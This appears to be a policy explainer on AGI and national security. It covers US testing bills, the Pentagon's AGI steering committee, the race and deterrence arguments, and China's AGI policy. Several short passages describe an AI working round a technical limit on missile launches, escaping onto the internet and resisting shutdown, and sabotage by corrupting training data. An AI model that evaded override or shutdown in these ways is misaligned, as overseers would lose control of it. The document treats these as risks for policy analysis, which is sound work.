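In the earlier example, testers discovered on 20 April that a model could break into hospital software. Order 14409 would have allowed the company to refuse the testing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the company to cooperate before releasing the model to anyone, if the model was large enough. The bill would not cover a smaller model that was exceptionally good at hacking, because it would fall below the computing threshold. The NSA's benchmark is better suited to identifying such a model, provided that the developer lets the NSA test it or has already released it.

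Hawley and Blumenthal also define "artificial superintelligence" as a system that could work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that might escape human control. Because the system need not exceed people, this definition is closer to what most researchers call AGI, with a capacity for self-improvement added. They would have the Energy Department study the danger and give Congress options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. Sanders and Casar would instead prohibit superintelligence.

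People disagree about compulsory tests partly because they have different companies in mind. A careful developer may cooperate without a law, so compulsory testing would delay it for little gain in safety, but a reckless developer is the most likely to refuse a voluntary test. Trump's officials worry more about the burden, and argue that excessive regulation would weaken the United States against China. That is a stronger objection to a slow or badly staffed programme than to testing itself, because a model that breaks into American hospitals' computer systems would do little to help the United States compete with China.

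The Senate sent the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to its Commerce Committee, and Congress has enacted neither that bill nor the Sanders–Casar ban. If they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

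## What have defence ministries been told to plan for?

Congress has passed a law on AGI that binds the Pentagon, though none that binds AI companies. The law is section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. It requires senior officers and officials to work out how they would test, use and control AI systems more advanced than any in existence, and to report by 31 January 2027. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has given existing models to more than a million people.

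### What section 1535 asks for

The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, co-chair the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its other members include the deputy heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the chief digital and AI officer. Together, the members decide much of what the Pentagon buys and how its forces train, so they could carry out much of their own advice. The under secretary for policy, who helps to approve autonomous weapons, has no reserved seat, but the secretary of defence can add people from any part of the department.

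The text in AGORA gives the committee six duties. The broadest is to write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, up to and including AGI. Congress wants the policy to be ready before such systems exist. That is difficult because a model that did not yet exist when Trump signed the act may be in daily use by the time the committee reports.

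To inform this policy, the committee must also study which technologies might lead to AGI, and over what periods. Congress listed frontier models, agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps) and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. It also listed neuromorphic computing, in which hardware imitates the brain's nerve cells, as well as cognitive science, new chip designs and infrastructure. The list sensibly does not assume that AGI will come from larger chatbots, since researchers disagree about the route. But it is a lot for a committee of generals and under secretaries to assess in a year.

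The committee must also assess where the technology, operations and military doctrine of America's adversaries are heading, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop defences against their use of advanced AI.

The committee's remaining two tasks concern American forces. It must analyse the effects of building advanced or general-purpose AI into the Pentagon's own networks, especially the effects on commanders who would rely on it. It must also write a strategy for adopting such systems, with measurable goals, an estimate of the money and staff required, and guardrails to preserve "appropriate human decision making" as far as is practical. In the strategy, the committee must assess whether people could override an AI system through technical, policy or other operational controls.

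Suppose an AI system allocates air-defence missiles across a region during an attack. A rule that a colonel may overrule it is a policy control, but is of little use if the system makes hundreds of decisions a minute. A technical control might stop the system after it had fired a certain number of missiles, until somebody approved more, but a much more capable system might find a way round that limit to achieve its objective. Section 1535 mentions misuse and human override but not the possibility that a system might resist override, so the committee could address every item on Congress's list without examining the kind of loss of control that most worries AGI researchers.

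### What changed from Rounds's bill

Rounds introduced S. 2604 on 31 July 2025, and House and Senate negotiators unveiled the final wording that December, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. The negotiators kept the co-chairs, membership list and dates he had proposed. They renamed the committee, dropped the definition of AGI, and otherwise mainly changed what the committee would study.

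| Matter | U.S. Congress, S. 2604 | AGORA, section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AGI | Advanced AI, including AGI |
| Policy for systems beyond today's | Not mentioned | Required |
| Adversaries | Their progress "towards the goal" of AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Technical guardrails too, and an assessment of human override |
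| Resources | Could include purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
| Private sector | Public–private partnerships as a means of adoption | Not mentioned in the strategy |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds assumed in his wording that America's adversaries were trying to build AGI. The law leaves the question open, so the committee can report that one of them is not. This is an improvement, because the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission offered little evidence of a race when it called for a crash programme in 2024.

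The negotiators also made a substantial change on funding by removing the examples of purchase commitments and loan guarantees. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that may not exist yet, and a loan guarantee obliges the government to pay if the borrower cannot. Both transfer some of a developer's risk to taxpayers. A committee that has to estimate funding could still recommend them.

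The law requires more on human control than Rounds's bill did, but its wider subject makes AGI easier to neglect. The bill would have required the committee to discuss AGI, whereas the law would let it spend most of its time on near-term chatbots and drone software.

### Has the Committee met?

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reported in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, that as of 30 June no public material showed whether he had done so or whether the committee had met. No membership list or findings appear to have come out since. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's formation or meetings, so the lack of public information does not prove that Hegseth missed the deadline.

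The law gives some seats to holders of particular jobs, so some members can be identified. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, has a seat and also belongs to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so he could carry ideas between the two bodies. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, was entitled to a seat when he gave evidence to a House subcommittee on 14 May, six weeks after the deadline. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes the Pentagon's AI work over seven pages without mentioning the committee or AGI. The hearing was about the department's current technology, so the omission is weak evidence that the committee did not exist, but better evidence that AGI was not among the topics he most wanted to raise with Congress.

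Basumallik and colleagues calculate that, even on schedule, the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, so its members may hand the work to subordinates who can draft a report but cannot settle a dispute between the Army and the Air Force. Basumallik and colleagues still think the committee could be valuable, because the Pentagon has used similar bodies to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, and planning for AGI might otherwise lose out to more immediate business. After its report, the committee will have 11 months to put its findings into practice before it expires, though the law does not require it to produce anything more in that time.

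On 3 March Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote to Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days and to suggest what the committee should study. His letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), is more precise than the statute. Banks asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly, whether this could give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would notice if China were close to achieving it. He also asked how well American agencies could find a secret Chinese data centre from signs such as its power supply, cooling and chip purchases.

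This information would be useful whatever one's policy, since officials need to know what the other side is building both to win a race and to check that it is keeping an agreement. But all six of Banks's suggested topics concern China or competition with it. None covers whether American commanders could control an advanced system of their own, which is the subject of much of section 1535.

The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the January report. That part may contain little about adversaries, because the committee can put sensitive assessments in a classified annex, but it should at least show whether the members have agreed on a policy for systems that approach AGI or have only described the need for one.

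### The priority on adoption

Hegseth's own AI strategy, a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, is mainly about using AI quickly. Basumallik and colleagues quote its slogan, "speed wins", and its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant alignment of AI systems with human goals or merely agreement between offices, but either way he was telling his subordinates not to wait. In June Trump gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could bring in the most advanced models quickly.

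The most visible result is GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models. The Pentagon unveiled it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, beginning with Google's Gemini. By May, according to Stanley, it had over 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 deployed AI agents, and more than 30,000 people had received training. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that versions of OpenAI's and Starshield AI's models were added on 31 August. A dispute over contract terms kept Anthropic's Claude out. The approved models can handle sensitive but unclassified data, and much of the work is routine, such as filling in travel forms.

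Stanley said two data systems, including the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and select targets, had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in weeks during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He said targeting now took seconds instead of days. These are an official's claims about his own programmes, and he gave no figure for mistaken strikes. If they are roughly right, commanders already face the practical problem of supervising systems that work faster than people do, even though these systems are well short of AGI.

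Stanley also described plans for computing centres of more than 100 megawatts, where the Pentagon could train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. He did not present them as a route to AGI, but a government that wanted to build AGI itself would need such centres. The plan is more concrete than anything the Steering Committee has made public so far.

The officials responsible for caution about AI have had fewer resources. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises an October report on the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. A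 working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said the division had not organised meetings because of other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter.

Some of that other work was about safety, so the empty posts don't show that officials had abandoned safety. But the council's history suggests that the Steering Committee may run into similar trouble, because it also depends on staff with other jobs. By contrast, the Pentagon created a task force to speed up the use of GenAI.mil, and ExecutiveGov reports that it has already placed technical experts in operational units.

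Congress has also asked for checks on the models in use. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a team under the chief digital and AI officer to develop a standard assessment method by 1 June 2027. The Pentagon must finish assessing its major AI systems by 1 January 2028, the day after the Steering Committee expires. The committee may therefore have to plan for future systems without a full assessment of current ones.

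The law also requires the Pentagon to assess only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year, and it excludes systems used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might be available to very few people. A model approaching AGI would probably be used only by a small research team for its first months, and the law would not require the Pentagon to assess it during that time.

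The Pentagon's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" has made its intentions harder to judge. At the end of September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for robots and drones. Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?* reports that in the same speech he listed "superintelligence" among the things that had already made cheap, precise weapons widespread. In November the Pentagon renamed Stanley's old office the "Super Intelligence Office", but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission and existing programmes did not change.

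### The defence act for 2027

Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, made the boldest proposal for the next act. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), dated 16 June, would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer. Its staff would run wargames on crises involving AGI and plan how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters in such a crisis. They would also study whether the rules for protecting nuclear secrets could help keep AGI out of adversaries' hands.

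Harrigan also wanted the Pentagon to assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI. Asking only for a study was more cautious than the Commission's 2024 recommendation of a crash programme. The project itself, however, would give the government a larger role, because the Commission had apparently expected private companies to do most of the building.

Unlike section 1535, the amendment defines AGI, as a system that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion, research and self-improvement. The comparison with experts makes this definition stricter than Rounds's test in one respect, but it is more useful to a defence planner because it lists abilities that matter to defence. The Pentagon would develop finer definitions for different tiers of AGI.

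An amendment filed with the Rules Committee becomes part of the bill only if the House considers and adopts it. Reports of the bill's passage do not make clear whether the House adopted this one, so it is safest to treat it as one member's proposal.

The other AI provisions mostly concern present systems. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. It would set up a programme to record and fix AI failures and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, which could give a future AGI committee evidence about how systems go wrong. The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved in June also included a framework for deploying new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee also favours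 adoption, and MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* describes its plan for AI agents throughout the department and a possible command for autonomous systems.

In early December negotiators were close to publishing a joint text. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The bills would serve the same aim as Banks's letter, but by making it harder for China to build advanced AI, whereas the letter sought to find out how far China had got. Both chambers still had to pass the final act, and it was not yet clear which of the Pentagon's new AI duties would survive.

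### Britain and NATO

Britain put AGI into government policy in its *National AI Strategy* of 2021, before the United States required its armed forces to plan for it. But ministers left the coordination to a civilian unit. The Ministry of Defence's own AI strategy, published in June 2022, was largely a plan for adopting AI, and one of its main objectives was to make the ministry an "AI ready" organisation.

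NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024. One of its principles of responsible use, governability, is that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This resembles the human override in section 1535. But the principle covers all military AI, including software far simpler than AGI, so it is evidence that NATO is concerned about control, not that it is planning for AGI. It also does not explain how an operator could switch off a system capable enough to anticipate the attempt.

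## Would AGI give one state a decisive military advantage?

Much of the military interest in AGI depends on an argument with three premises. The first is that AGI, or a superintelligence that soon followed it, would give its owner weapons or intelligence that no rival could withstand. The second is that the first state to build it could keep its lead. The third is that rivals are already racing to build it, so a state that holds back will be at their mercy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", a 
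passage Katzke and Futerman quote in *The Manhattan Trap*. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, makes a similar case to soldiers and proposes a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the "Free World" win the race and survive its victory.

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a crash programme to build AGI. This makes sense only if AGI would give a decisive advantage, the lead would last, and other countries are already racing to build it. If the advantage were large but not decisive, the loser would be weaker but still independent. If the lead lasted only a few months, coming second would be tolerable. If no other country were racing, an American programme might start a race.

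### RAND's five problems

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has taken a broader view of the danger. Its researchers Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper on AGI in February 2025. Mitre presented it the next month to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Mike Rounds, who introduced his bill for an AGI steering committee four months later. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of the profession.

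He called the most dramatic problem "wonder weapons". An AGI might find so many flaws in an enemy's networks that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike", leaving the victim unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. But the victim might still have its missiles, so even a perfect cyberattack would not necessarily win a war against a nuclear power.

Mitre considered slower changes under "systemic shifts". AGI might make it easier to find forces than to hide them, or favour large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. He argued from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well tends to matter more than making the breakthrough, so an army that didn't invent AGI first could still benefit more from it than the one that did.

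The other three problems would concern even a government that had no interest in developing AGI first. An AGI could be a "malicious mentor" that explained to amateurs how to make dangerous weapons, although they would still have to build them. It might also act independently, escape onto the internet and resist being switched off. Finally, the pursuit of AGI could cause instability before anyone succeeded, because a state may attack or arm itself in response to what it thinks a rival is about to achieve.

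Only the wonder-weapon problem gives a state a strong reason to develop AGI first. Mitre's point about adoption is a reason to train soldiers and change procurement, which a state can do with models that others developed. The risk of instability is a reason to avoid appearing to race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that later tested such situations.

NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a talk that June in which Mitre warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, strict secrecy might keep a dangerous model away from amateurs but convince a rival government that the model's owner was preparing a surprise.

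### How decisive would the weapons have to be?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction; Eric Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on AI; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which supplies AI developers and the Pentagon. The paper distinguishes two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state defeat others in most contests while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. Next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's power grid might provide it. A "strategic monopoly" would go further and subject every rival to one state's will.

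To gain a monopoly, a state would need AI that could defeat nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, or locate every mobile missile launcher. It might also design a missile defence that stopped whatever survived a first strike. Even an attacker that destroyed 95 of an enemy's 100 deliverable warheads would still face possible retaliation from the other five, and it could not rehearse the whole operation beforehand.

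The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could meet this standard. He contributed a chapter to the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his argument that a threatened state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He also points out that a brilliant design must still go through procurement and production before it becomes a weapon.

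Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are right, but that is not evidence that the threat is probable. AI agents have recently broken into companies' systems, which shows that models can already do real damage in cyberspace. But finding a submarine depends on physics and sensors as well as software, so we can infer little about it from models' skill at hacking.

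A state could dangerously overestimate either its own advantage from AGI or a rival's. AI's military value is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles, so two governments may each believe that they would win a war. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

### Could the first state stay ahead?

The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI might speed up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Its owner makes 10,000 copies and sets them to designing better systems. Even if this speeds up research only tenfold, the owner makes a decade of progress in a year. A rival that started six months behind and had no such system would be about nine and a half years behind by the end of that year, measured at the old pace of research.

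Katzke and Futerman accept that such a leap is possible, but they argue that a decisive advantage requires one. If progress were gradual, other states would see where it was heading and catch up, steal the technology or intervene. They add that the lead disappears if rivals can steal the model's weights, but that protecting the weights gives rivals more reason to attack.

A faster leap would make a decisive advantage more likely, but it would also leave less time to develop methods of controlling the system. The leading country would then be more likely to lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman also ask who inside the winning country would hold the power. A company, project leader or security agency with a machine able to defeat foreign armies could probably defeat domestic opponents too, which would make a coup easier. If the United States won, a coup might destroy the democracy that the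 victory was supposed to protect.

Other critics question whether a state's power comes mainly from inventing new technology. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who compared AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology. On this view, the benefits spread gradually through the economy and the armed forces, so a country can remain competitive without being at the technical frontier. Its power would depend mainly on how many engineers it has, how quickly its factories adapt and whether its generals are willing to reorganise.

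Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument for treating AI as a "normal" technology. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it and from the spread of those products among users. A language model is an invention, a code editor built on it is a product, and people who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. He stresses the "big gap between models and products", since a high test score does not show whether a product is useful. A navy with the world's best model might likewise wait years for sensors, ships and crews that could make use of it.

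The Pentagon's experience gives each side some support. Its portal for commercial models gained more than a million users within months, so access can spread very quickly. But some of that use is for routine tasks such as filling in travel forms, and doing those faster does not change the balance of power.

Someone can accept that early effects will be gradual and still reject Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion. In the Substack essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. She wants the United States to keep control of AI's direction. The disagreement is partly about whether AI itself will shorten the later stages. An AGI that could run factories and redesign procurement might remove some of the delays the diffusion argument depends on, while one confined to a data centre would face most of them.

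### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues take the possibility of a strategic monopoly seriously, yet they oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI. They expect China to detect such a project by satellite and prevent its completion. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. Each state refrains from a bid for dominance because it knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

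The sabotage could begin with espionage. A government might then bribe an employee to alter training data, or have hackers secretly corrupt the model so that it performed worse. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, followed by wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They say the great powers already face this standoff by default, but recommend preparing more cyberattacks to maintain it.

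A state could try to protect its project by putting the computers underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, while insiders and hackers could still attack it. The paper recommends instead that states agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. It also calls for building data centres far from cities and for inspections that can distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

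Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a project, a question that David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and other commentators have debated. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. On this point they cite a RAND working paper and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's commentary *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They accept that leaders might take the risk if they could see an intelligence explosion under way.

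Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage need not start a war, because training runs often go wrong by themselves and a failure leaves few signs of an attack. But a project leader who blames a software fault will start again. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, so Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. An attack obvious enough to serve as a warning is more likely to cause a war than a covert one.

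Timing is another difficulty. Nuclear retaliation would follow an attack that everyone could see, but a state that relied on sabotage would have to act before its rival finished, using intelligence about what a data centre was doing. If research had accelerated tenfold, a three-month delay in noticing would let the rival make what would once have been two and a half years of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because states could not verify it, but their own proposal requires much of the same information. Under their proposal, however, a suspicious state could act without proof, which makes the threat more credible and an attack on a harmless project more likely.

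### War games and exercises

No state has had to decide whether to attack a rival to stop it from developing AGI, so researchers have used games to study the decision. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2024 war game in which the runners-up in a race to transformative AI regularly entered direct military conflict with other players. This result supports their fear of preventive attack. But the players knew that the game was about transformative AI, and its designers decided how powerful the technology would be. Rendall and colleagues suggest that real policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slower to attack than the players in a game.

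RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises focus on Washington's first response, and RAND says they simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that recommends a response to the president. Participants receive a scenario that is both an immediate crisis for American security and a step towards a future transformed by AI. A person playing the national security adviser then leads a discussion of what it means. Predd and colleagues used this format for the "Two Moonshots" scenario in their October 2025 report. Such a discussion can expose gaps in planning, such as when nobody in the room knows which agency should act. It is much weaker evidence about what AGI could do, because the scenario's writers decide that in advance.

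Contributors to RAND's volume on the race disagreed about its effects. Sarah Kreps argued that faster development could improve strategic stability, while Miles Brundage warned that unbridled competition "invites disaster". *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from a separate workshop, urges governments to prepare for a full range of outcomes, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

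### When does racing stop being rational?

A simple mathematical model can show which beliefs make a race attractive. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

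When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. The extra chance is worth *s* × *e*, the value of winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has only added to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(2*e*). Full caution is therefore rational once µ is at least 2*e*, when skill matters enough, or the teams hate each other little enough, that cutting corners brings no net benefit.

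With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity removes the risk, while having five teams at maximum enmity raises it to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also increase the risk. If the two hostile teams learn both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. This is a problem for proposals that rely on openness, although inspectors could try to check a state's precautions without revealing its progress.

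Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster was never worse than a hated rival's success. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, a cautious state can still win and has no risk of causing a disaster, while a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing one. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A disaster is a loss of *C* for both states, so *C* = 4 means that disaster is four times as bad as victory is good.

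Suppose the two states are equally capable and the outcome depends fairly predictably on effort. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If one races and the other is cautious, the racing state wins about 82% of the time under the model's formula. One state's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Cost of disaster (*C*) | Both cautious | Race against a cautious rival | Stay cautious against a racing rival | Both race |
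|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both states would be better off if neither raced. Racing against a cautious rival stops being the better choice when *C* reaches about 1.6. Against a rival that is already racing, the threshold is about 8.9. It is higher because a state that slows down alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18% but reduces the chance of disaster only from 15% to about 12%. The chance of disaster falls so little because the rival will probably win and may cause the disaster anyway.

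The probability of disaster matters as much as its severity. If *C* is 1 and the odds of winning stay the same, racing is no longer worthwhile once the risk of disaster reaches about 19% against a cautious rival, or about 47% against one that is also racing.

The result also depends on whether AGI would be a decisive weapon. If losing safely is worth half as much as winning, because the technology spreads or the loser keeps its nuclear deterrent, the two values of *C* fall to about 0.3 and 3.9. Fearon's and Ding's doubts about a decisive advantage are therefore reasons for caution, even for someone whose view of AI's danger hasn't changed.

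A large lead gives only the leader more reason to be cautious. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states were cautious. If *C* is 2, the leader should be cautious even if its rival races. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to about 33% by racing against a cautious leader, and will do so unless *C* is above about 3.7. An American lead would therefore make restraint safer for the United States but would not give China enough reason to show restraint too.

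These values are not measurements. Roussel and colleagues took the 15% risk from surveys of researchers, and they assume that caution removes all danger and that each state chooses only once. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, 15% is a very high risk by the standards of earlier weapons scientists. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Arthur Compton, a leader of the original Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

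Between the two thresholds, each state wants to be cautious if the other is and to race if the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race only 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its cautious rival gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even poor verification might be enough. But this result depends mostly on the low value of racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a state would need better than even odds that the other will hold back. If it were above 10, racing would always be the better choice, which is roughly what believers in a decisive advantage think.

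Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational government would build superintelligence. American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it and a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back. They consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so they build it. If an inspected agreement or better intelligence about Beijing's plans lowered their estimate for China to 5%, the same reasoning would lead them to wait.

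## Is China's government pursuing AGI?

The case for the United States racing to build AGI depends heavily on what China would do if the United States held back. Chinese officials have endorsed AGI research and funded some of it, and several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. But the Chinese government has not announced a national programme to build it, with a budget and a deadline. The main targets in its AI policy are for how widely people and businesses use AI.

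### The statements of 2023

On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the 24 most senior officials of the Chinese Communist Party, met to discuss the economy. Their published summary included one sentence on *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates the sentence as a call to attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence", create an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks. He notes that no earlier Politburo summary had promoted the idea.

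The sentence follows instructions about electric cars, charging stations and the power grid in the translation in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*. It was one item in a list of industries to encourage and gave no budget, date or definition. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, later explained the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", according to Heide. This describes something more ambitious than a versatile chatbot, though it doesn't compare the system with a person. Within a fortnight, China's leader, Xi Jinping, was urging the country to use AI to modernise its industry, Che reported in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*.

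The city of Beijing went further with its measures on AGI, which China Justice Observer dates to 23 May. In the official English version, the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) promised the "AGI sector" more computing power and better training data. According to Heide, the city also planned for Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise computing power for teams building large models. The city was therefore spending public money on what it called AGI.

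Most of that money was probably for large language models. The city wanted to use "AGI technologies" to answer residents' questions, help doctors with diagnoses and support bank customers, none of which requires a machine as able as a person. A later city plan cites the measures, and its American translators rendered the measures' title as "General Purpose" AI (*Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+*). However, the eleventh of the 21 measures promises research into the basic theory of AGI and into new routes to it, including general-purpose agents, brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting through a robot or a simulated body. This makes AGI an explicit research aim of the city, although the measures set no date for achieving it.

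Heide also found an early interest in safety. The city wanted more work on "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what people intend. Regulators would check models that could influence public opinion on a large scale. The Party worries about such influence whether or not a model is generally intelligent.

### AI Plus and the five-year plan

National leaders have since put more emphasis on practical use. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI development should be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to a translated report by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Paul Triolo, the strategist who had complained about Washington's obsession with AGI, explains in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* that Xi can use such sessions to signal his views to industry.

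The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the main national policy, AI Plus, in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The Council wants new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet both targets with systems well short of AGI. But the Council also told agencies to support several technical routes and new model designs, which allows the kind of research that Beijing's eleventh measure describes.

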